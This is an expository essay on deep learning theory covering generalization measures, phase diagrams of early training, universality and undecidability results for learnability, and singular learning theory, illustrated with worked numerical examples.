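Dziugaite and colleagues accept that useful theories have a limited scope. Even Newtonian mechanics would fail a worst-case test that included electrons near the speed of light, so such a test may seem too strict. A fair test covers only the conditions under which a theory is supposed to hold, but most of these measures come without a statement of those conditions.

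### Small changes that should not matter

A measure can also fail because it depends on something that doesn't affect the network's predictions. For example, doubling all the weights of a linear classifier leaves every prediction unchanged but doubles any bound proportional to the length of the weight vector. Dziugaite and colleagues use this case to explain why a bound can work for networks trained one way and fail after someone changes the weights directly.

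Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures for deep networks are fragile in a similar way. They trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with training sets of different sizes and recorded the path norm. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell as the training set grew. With Adam and the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and did not change in a consistent direction. With Adam's learning rate reduced to 0.001, it was between 100,000 and a million for small training sets and fell by a factor of 10,000 as the training set grew. The test error was nearly the same in all three cases.

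One proposal is that anyone who introduces a measure should report three checks. The measure should not change by orders of magnitude with the optimizer or learning rate if the test error stays the same. It should rank datasets correctly by difficulty. It should also not keep changing after the network has fitted all its training data. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was fairly stable when the optimizer changed, but it failed the second check because it gave almost the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

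Optimizers affect generalization, and Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when a different optimizer changes the predictions. They object only to large changes in a measure when the predictions and test error stay nearly the same. Stability alone is not enough, because counting weights is almost perfectly stable by their instability score but gives a useless bound. They prefer to measure the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. This measure ranked the three datasets correctly and followed their learning curves, but they calculate it with an infinite-width approximation, so it cannot reflect feature learning or the choice of optimizer.

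### Maps of regimes

Instead of testing one theory, some researchers vary several settings at once and map where the behavior changes. Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, mapped the first few steps of SGD. Their axes are the network's depth, 1/width and a number c, the learning rate times the sharpness at initialization. The descent lemma suggests a boundary at c = 2. They found three boundaries, which for two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 were at these values of c:

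| Network | Loss rises at first | Sharpness also rises at first | Training diverges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, width 512 | 2.82 | 5.65 | 17.14 |
| 10 layers, width 128 | 36.75 | 39.39 | 48.50 |

In very wide networks trained with squared error, the first boundary is near 2. In the deep, narrow network, the learning rate can be 18 times that high before the loss rises. A separate transition stays near c = 2 at every size. Above it, the sharpness drops steeply early in training, whether or not the loss rises.

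A two-layer linear network with a single training example shows why narrow networks tolerate higher learning rates. If the target is 0 and the current output is f, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the output by

1 − k + η²f²/w

where w is the width and k is η times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Suppose this sum is 2, its average value at initialization, and take η = 1.25 and f = 1, so that k = 2.5. At a width of 512 the factor is −1.50, and the loss, which is proportional to the square of the output, more than doubles. At a width of 2 the last term is 0.78, the factor is −0.72, and the loss falls by almost half.

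For other targets, the extra term is proportional to the initial output, so it should disappear if the network's initial output is zero. Kalra and Barkeshli tested this on eight-layer fully connected networks. When the initial output was zero, the first boundary no longer depended on the width.

This map comes close to what engineers have for gas flow, because anyone can calculate c before training, and Kalra and Barkeshli state where their results apply. For fully connected networks, the ratio of depth to width must be below about 1/16, since random differences between initializations hide the pattern at higher ratios. They also warn that other initializations and optimizers may give a different map.

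Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, mapped trained networks along two axes. The first, which they call load, describes the amount of training data relative to the network's size, and how noisy the labels are. The second, temperature, describes the randomness of training, which they increased with smaller batches, higher learning rates or stronger weight decay. In their main experiment, they varied the width and batch size of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and trained five networks for each combination.

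Two boundaries divide the map into four phases. The sharpness drops and the training loss falls more than tenfold across one boundary. Crossing the other makes it possible to join two separately trained networks by a path of low loss through the space of weights. Test accuracy was highest where sharpness was low, such paths connected the networks, and the networks gave similar outputs.

Sharpness alone would have been a poor guide. Some networks in the flat but unconnected phase had lower test accuracy than networks in the connected phase, even though they were equally flat. Randomizing more of the labels made the connections clearly worse but barely changed the sharpness.

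The main weakness of this map is that load and temperature are names for groups of settings. One cannot calculate them for a new network and look up its phase, as an engineer can calculate the Knudsen number of a gas flow and look up its regime. In a translation task, for instance, transformers remained unconnected up to the largest size tested, and finding the boundary would have required training larger ones.

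### What to measure for each theory

The table lists each family of theories with its main condition, a quantity that helps check that condition, and the most visible sign that the theory has failed.

| Theory | Condition | Quantity to measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC and norm-based bounds | i.i.d. examples, few relative to which the class is simple | the bound itself, at several training set sizes | it exceeds 100%, or rises while the test error falls |
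| compression and PAC-Bayes bounds | i.i.d. examples, and a file format or prior chosen before seeing them | compressed size relative to the number of examples | the bound is vacuous, or compression changes the predictions |
| fixed kernel | derivatives hardly change during training | relative change in the kernel | outputs differ from those of the linearized network |
| finite-width corrections | depth is small compared with width | depth/width, or the sum of 1/width over layers | the correction is as large as the quantity it corrects |
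| feature-learning limit and μP | width is large enough for the length of training and the batch size | loss and best learning rate at four or more widths | the best learning rate keeps drifting |
| descent lemma | sharpness stays below 2/learning rate | learning rate × sharpness / 2, throughout training | the loss rises on some full-batch steps |
| central flow | smooth network, full batches, moderate learning rate | distance between the flow and the averaged path | the paths separate, or training diverges |
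| SDE model of SGD | small steps, and noise that dominates the gradient | ratio of squared gradient to noise variance | results change when steps shrink but the noise stays the same |
| convex bound for schedules | gradients do not shrink towards zero | gradient size over the run | the predicted best learning rates are wrong |
| Gaussian data | the directions that matter for the target are Gaussian | distribution of the data along those directions | errors differ between real data and the Gaussian substitute |
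| scaling law | the recipe and mix of data stay fixed | error on larger runs that the fit did not use | the errors grow steadily with scale |

### The limits of testing

Some of these quantities take a lot of computation and memory to measure. For a network with 1,000 outputs and 10 million weights, the derivatives for a single image are 10 billion numbers, or 40 gigabytes at 32 bits each. *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022) reports that earlier studies of such networks therefore measured the kernel of only one output or of the sum of all outputs. The paper's faster algorithms can compute the full kernel for these networks. But for a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens, the kernel for one pair of inputs would have 2.5 billion entries, so testers would have to compute only a sample of them.

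The refinement test is practical only for networks smaller than the ones people care about. If the amount of data is fixed and computation grows as the square of the width, training networks at a half, a quarter and an eighth of the intended width adds about 33% to the computation needed for the main run. Doubling the intended width would add 300%. Developers therefore have to assume that a trend seen in smaller networks continues at larger widths.

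Many of these quantities, including the change in the kernel, the later sharpness and the size of the compressed network, can be measured only during or after training. They can help explain a finished run, but developers cannot use them to choose its settings. Small trial runs help if the quantity changes predictably with size. Developers can also measure sharpness from time to time and lower the learning rate when it gets too high. The ratio of depth to width and the number c are more convenient because they are known before training starts.

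Finally, a theory can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Zhang and Louis took the kind of compression bound that gave 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and examined the compressed network's training error and the allowance for complexity separately. The training error was large and rose towards the test error as the number of examples grew, while the KL divergence in the allowance hardly changed on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. They conclude that the bound is close to the test error mainly because the compressed network's training error is. The bound's tightness is therefore weak evidence that it explains why the original network generalizes.

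## Can a theory of deep learning state its own limits?

When a theory is tested from outside, its users have to find out where it applies. Simon and colleagues want the theory itself to include this information. They expect a "learning mechanics", a physics-like theory of how training changes a network, and list seven requirements for it. One is humility, meaning that the theory should be reliable in what it describes and explicit about what it cannot describe. They also predict that it will fail for many networks that are small, handcrafted or otherwise special.

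### The case for a learning mechanics

Some small pieces of the theory already meet this requirement. One that Simon and colleagues mention is a conservation law for linear networks. Take a network with two weights, a and b, whose output is ab, and train it towards y with the loss ½(ab − y)². If the steps are infinitely small, a² − b² never changes. With a learning rate η, working out a single step gives

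new (a² − b²) = old (a² − b²) × (1 − η²r²)

where r = ab − y is the current error. At η = 0.01 and r = 1, the "conserved" quantity shrinks by 0.01% per step. Anyone who uses the law can calculate ηr and knows how wrong the law is.

Simon and colleagues base their optimism about a broader theory on solvable models, infinite limits, empirical laws, rules for setting hyperparameters, and similarities between differently built networks. The similarities matter most for the range of validity, because a law tested on a few networks is more likely to hold for others if they all behave alike. Image generators with different architectures, for instance, can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. Separately trained networks also develop similar internal representations, and the similarity increases with size and performance. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows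 all the settings in which this happens, and that it depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

The prediction about small and handcrafted networks is reasonable but vague. "Small" has no fixed meaning, since the width at which networks start to behave alike depends on the task, and "handcrafted" is not a quantity. Until someone replaces these words with measurable terms, a defender of the theory can dismiss any counterexample as a special case.

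### Is there enough theory to need limits?

Simon and colleagues name some practical uses of deep learning theory besides setting hyperparameters, including new optimizers and a kernel-based method for tracing a model's behavior to its training data, although a common objection is that theory has few such uses. In an interview published by Imbue, the AI company that funds his research, Simon also counts the exponents that AI companies measure when they scale up their models as an early form of theory. Including these exponents makes theory look more useful, but any that nobody can explain are only fits to data.

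Another objection is that the theory is narrower in scope than the title *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* suggests. Learning mechanics deals with coarse quantities such as loss and sharpness, not with which algorithm a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues accept this. They compare their theory to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to identify the parts of a trained network that carry out particular computations) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. Under this division, a developer could not use even a finished learning mechanics to determine whether a model is honest, because that question falls outside the theory's subject.

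*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* retracts part of the writer's earlier, more skeptical review. The writer had seen μP as the work of one genius in a field without a coherent tradition. After rereading the literature, they found that it grew out of earlier Google Brain research on how signals pass through random networks, and they now think this tradition has built on its own results and made predictions that were confirmed. They still think it is far from established that theory will explain why SGD generalizes, why particular architectures work or which features networks learn. In reply to a reader, they add that μP is probably not relevant to safety.

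The retraction seems justified but small. Learning that μP builds on a long line of earlier work doesn't add to the list of applications, but it makes further ones more likely.

### Networks that can imitate any learner

A more fundamental objection is that no theory could give a complete account of when training works. The argument uses a theorem from *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) about efficient learning, in which the amount of computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

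1. If any efficient algorithm can learn a problem from examples, SGD can train some network of manageable size to learn it almost as well. This is the theorem.
2. Training such a network is itself an efficient algorithm. Networks trained by SGD can therefore learn exactly those problems that are efficiently learnable by any method.
3. A complete theory would say, for every network, every choice of starting weights and every problem, whether training succeeds.
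4. Such a theory would settle which problems are efficiently learnable.
5. Some of these questions have been open for decades, and the security of some cryptography depends on the answers. We therefore should not expect a complete theory.

The argument is sound, but it shows that a complete theory would be extremely hard to find, not that one is impossible.

The networks in the theorem are also very unlike ordinary ones. Abbe and Sandon in effect build a computer out of a network. Some parts carry out computations and are designed so that training leaves them unchanged. Other parts serve as memory, and SGD writes to them by changing particular weights in a controlled way. SGD changes nothing when the network already gives the right answer, which could bias what the memory records. The construction prevents this by adding random bits to each input. The starting weights do not depend on the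 function to be learned, but they have to be chosen carefully, whereas developers usually start from random weights.

The theorem also requires a batch size of one. Abbe and Sandon prove that full-batch gradient descent with a little noise cannot learn parities, whatever the starting weights. In a parity problem, each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the label is the product of the entries at certain hidden positions. With 20 entries there are about a million possible parities, all uncorrelated. If a function has an average square of 1, its squared correlations with all the parities add up to 1, so they average about one in a million. The full-batch gradient depends on the hidden positions only through such correlations, and a little noise is enough to hide them.

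Methods that use individual examples can avoid this problem. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, can usually find the hidden positions from slightly more than 20 examples, and a purpose-built network trained by SGD can imitate it. By contrast, the theorem rules out success for noisy full-batch training in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps once the number of entries n is large enough. At n = 1,000, that would be about 10³⁰ steps.

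Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to use SGD in place of the algorithm it imitates, but they conclude that any proof of a limit on what deep learning can do must add conditions on the network or its training. A learning mechanics also has to exclude handcrafted networks, because otherwise its laws would have to hold for every efficient learning algorithm.

### Undecidable learning problems

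Other results seem to go further and show that some questions about learning have no answer. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2019) describes a problem whose learnability nobody can prove or disprove from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics.

Ben-David and colleagues study a problem in which an unknown distribution puts all its probability on a finite or countably infinite set of numbers between 0 and 1. The learner sees a sample and must name a finite set of numbers that contains nearly all the probability. The researchers show that this problem is equivalent to a game. Alice receives a finite set of numbers and passes a few of them on to Bob, who must name a finite set that contains everything Alice received. The problem is learnable if Alice never needs to pass on more than some fixed number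 of values.

With whole numbers, Alice needs to send only her largest number, and Bob names every whole number up to it. With real numbers, the answer depends on the continuum hypothesis and related statements about infinite sets. The continuum hypothesis says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If it is true, the real numbers can be ordered so that the predecessors of each number can be listed and labeled 1, 2, 3 and so on. Alice then sends two of her numbers. The first is x, the one that comes last in this order, and the second is whichever of the others has the highest label in x's list. Bob names x and every number in the list up to that label.

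Two messages are therefore enough. Ben-David and colleagues prove that after m examples, the learner's set then misses on average at most 2/(m + 1) of the probability, or 1% after 199 examples. But if there are infinitely many sizes of infinity between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, no fixed number of messages is enough and the problem is not learnable. ZFC is consistent with both possibilities.

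This has almost no bearing on actual networks. A computer stores numbers with finite precision, so it can represent only finitely many between 0 and 1, and the learner can name all of them without seeing any data. The strategy with two messages also uses an ordering of the real numbers that no program can compute. *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2019) argues similarly that the problem isn't really undecidable, because no algorithm solves it. Ben-David and colleagues themselves say the case may not arise in practice. Their main point is that no quantity like the VC dimension can characterize learnability in a setting this general.

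Researchers have since found more cases. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) gives one in which the class has a VC dimension of only two. This is consistent with the classic theorem that a class with finite VC dimension is learnable, because the theorem is about learning from ordinary labeled examples, and here the learner sees only positive ones.

"Undecidable" can mean that a statement is independent of the axioms or that no computer program can always find the answer, a distinction Taylor (2019) draws in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves that learnability is undecidable in the second sense for ordinary yes/no classification, which is closer to practice. A simple example shows how this can affect networks. Suppose a program builds a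 network for each input size n, and first runs some other program for n steps. If the other program has stopped by then, the first program builds a network with all weights at zero, which can learn only a constant. Otherwise, it builds one that trains well. Training then works at all large sizes exactly when the other program never stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

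It follows that no method can decide when training works for every family of networks that a program can build. But nobody needs a method that general, because, as the 2021 paper points out, people can usually choose which class of models to use. For example, a fixed architecture with a million 32-bit weights has a VC dimension of at most 32 million, because the class contains at most 2^(32 million) models.

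### Useful conditions without a complete theory

A theory of deep learning can give the conditions under which its guarantees hold for one kind of network, even if the conditions for other kinds are unknown. Similarly, engineers can use the equations of fluid dynamics without being able to predict when turbulence will begin in every possible flow.

*On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) proves a limit on what fully connected networks that start from random weights can learn. The random weights don't distinguish one input from another, so if such a network can learn a function, it can also learn every version of the function with its inputs reordered. When these versions are mostly uncorrelated with each other, noisy gradient descent cannot learn them, for the same reason it cannot learn parities.

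Suppose there are 100 inputs and the target is the product of k of them. Reordering the inputs gives these numbers of versions:

| k | Versions |
|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 |
| 50 | 10²⁹ |
| 99 | 100 |

The only learnable products are therefore those of a few inputs or of nearly all inputs. Abbe and Boix-Adserà extend this to other functions, proving that for random inputs of +1s and −1s, noisy gradient descent can do noticeably better than always answering zero if and only if the function is noticeably correlated with one of these products. Two-layer networks can learn all such functions to this extent, so greater depth doesn't help.

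This boundary is exact, but it concerns only doing noticeably better than zero, which is much weaker than reaching low error. For low error, an earlier study of very wide two-layer networks found a stricter condition on functions of a few inputs. Roughly, it must be possible to order the products in the target so that each adds at most one new input. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ meets this condition, but x₁x₂x₃ alone does not. Abbe and Boix-Adserà extend one half of this result, that the condition is necessary, to other networks whose training treats all inputs alike.

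They also prove a limit for SGD with a batch size of one. If parities with noisy labels are hard to learn, fully connected networks with Gaussian starting weights cannot efficiently learn the sum of the inputs modulo 8 from noisy labels. Unlike Shamir's similar theorem, this one does not require preprocessing the data.

Feature learning has no comparable boundary yet. Telgarsky's *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory* puts necessary and sufficient conditions for it first on a list of open problems. The only general tool, the neural tangent kernel, describes networks that do not learn features. In 2024, Margalit Glasgow proved that SGD on a two-layer ReLU network learns the product of two inputs, but according to Telgarsky the result does not hold with standard starting weights or with a product of three inputs. He lists the case of practical networks,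 including transformers, as unknown.

Telgarsky suggests a way around this, which he calls conditional theory: assuming that gradient descent quickly finds a solution with low loss and limited complexity by some measure, and then proving what follows. Computer scientists have long proved theorems this way from the unproven assumption that P ≠ NP. The assumption about gradient descent has the advantage that experimenters can check it on trained networks, once somebody proposes the right measure. Telgarsky considers that choice still wide open for fully connected networks.

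### Singular learning theory as a test case

Singular learning theory shows how hard it can be to find the limits of a theory even when its formulas are precise. Sumio Watanabe developed it for Bayesian learning in models where many different weights give the same function, as they do in neural networks. Bayesian learning starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and increases the share of those that explain the data well. For the region around a given solution, Watanabe's expansion says that after n examples

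−ln(share of the probability) = n × loss + λ ln n + smaller terms

up to a constant that is the same for all solutions. Here λ is the learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set. If the loss may exceed its minimum by up to ε, the volume of acceptable weights shrinks as ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. For a single weight w with an excess loss of w², the acceptable range is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. If the excess loss is w⁴, then λ = ¼. The λ ln n term arises because n examples rule out most weights with an excess loss well above 1/n, leaving a volume of about n^−λ.

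Suppose a network can settle on either of two solutions. The complex one has a loss that is lower by 0.001 per example, but its λ is higher by 10. The leading terms then compare as follows:

| Examples | Advantage of the complex solution (0.001n) | Advantage of the simple solution (10 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 69 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 108 |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 |
| 170,000 | 170 | 120 |

These numbers are logarithms, so at 50,000 examples the simple solution is about 10²⁵ times as probable as the complex one. Above roughly 117,000 examples, the complex solution is more probable. The odds go from 100 to 1 in favor of the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it over only about 10,000 examples.

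The number of examples at which the change happens is much less certain, because the smaller terms include a constant that the leading terms leave out. If the constant favors the simple solution by 50, the preferred solution changes at about 170,000 examples. If it favors the complex one by 50, the change happens at about 60,000. A constant of this size is quite possible, since with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1 on each weight, a difference of 100 between the squared lengths of the two weight vectors is enough to produce it. At 100 examples, the constant would be larger than the λ term, which is 46.

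### Can only experiments settle it?

Readers of *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* disagreed about this problem in the comments. A defender of singular learning theory conceded that at any given sample size n, the supposedly smaller terms of the expansion may be the larger ones. He argued that similar expansions throughout applied mathematics and physics have the same limitation but are still very successful, and that only experiments can show when they are valid. He also denied that singular learning theory is a theory of infinite data, citing examples in Watanabe's textbooks where it works for ordinary sample sizes.

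A critic replied that one can also estimate the smaller terms, or work out some cases exactly. The critic guessed that Bayesian networks usually start to generalize well before the leading terms dominate, especially if they have many more weights than examples.

The critic is right that theory can sometimes answer the question. Take a model with 1,000 separate weights, each between −1 and 1 with a uniform prior, and let each add an excess loss of 0.0001w². The total λ is 500. With 1,000 examples, the λ term is 500 × ln 1,000, or about 3,450. The exact value, which can be calculated in this case, is only about 33. The data have hardly limited the weights, so the volume of acceptable weights has not yet begun to shrink as the expansion assumes.

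For the expansion to be accurate, the control parameter, which is the number of examples times the curvature, must be well above 1, but in this case it is about 0.1. At a million examples it is about 100, and the expansion is accurate if it includes the constant, though the λ term alone is still almost three times too large. This supports the critic's doubts about networks with many more weights than examples, because many directions in a large network are nearly flat. But it doesn't refute the defender, because much of the error may cancel when one compares two solutions of the same network.

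Nobody can calculate the exact value of λ for real networks, so the defender is right that experiments are needed. The critic doubts that these experiments measure λ, since their estimates may be far from its true value. Experimenters can check their estimates on deep linear networks, for which theorists have a formula for λ, but an estimation method that is accurate on those networks could still be wrong for a transformer.

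Even an accurate expansion would describe Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Bayesian learning compares all settings of the weights at once, while SGD follows a single path from its starting point. At 50,000 examples, a network that starts close to the complex solution may stay there, although the simple one has 10²⁵ times the Bayesian probability. The defender agrees that singular learning theory does not explain why SGD generalizes, but expects Bayesian probabilities to determine much of where SGD goes.

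The example with two solutions suggests how to test this. One could train many networks from different starting points, on training sets of several sizes, and count how many reach each solution. If Bayesian probabilities largely determine the outcome, the solution that most runs reach should change from the simple one to the complex one over a narrow range of sizes. If the starting point matters more, the proportions should change gradually or not at all.
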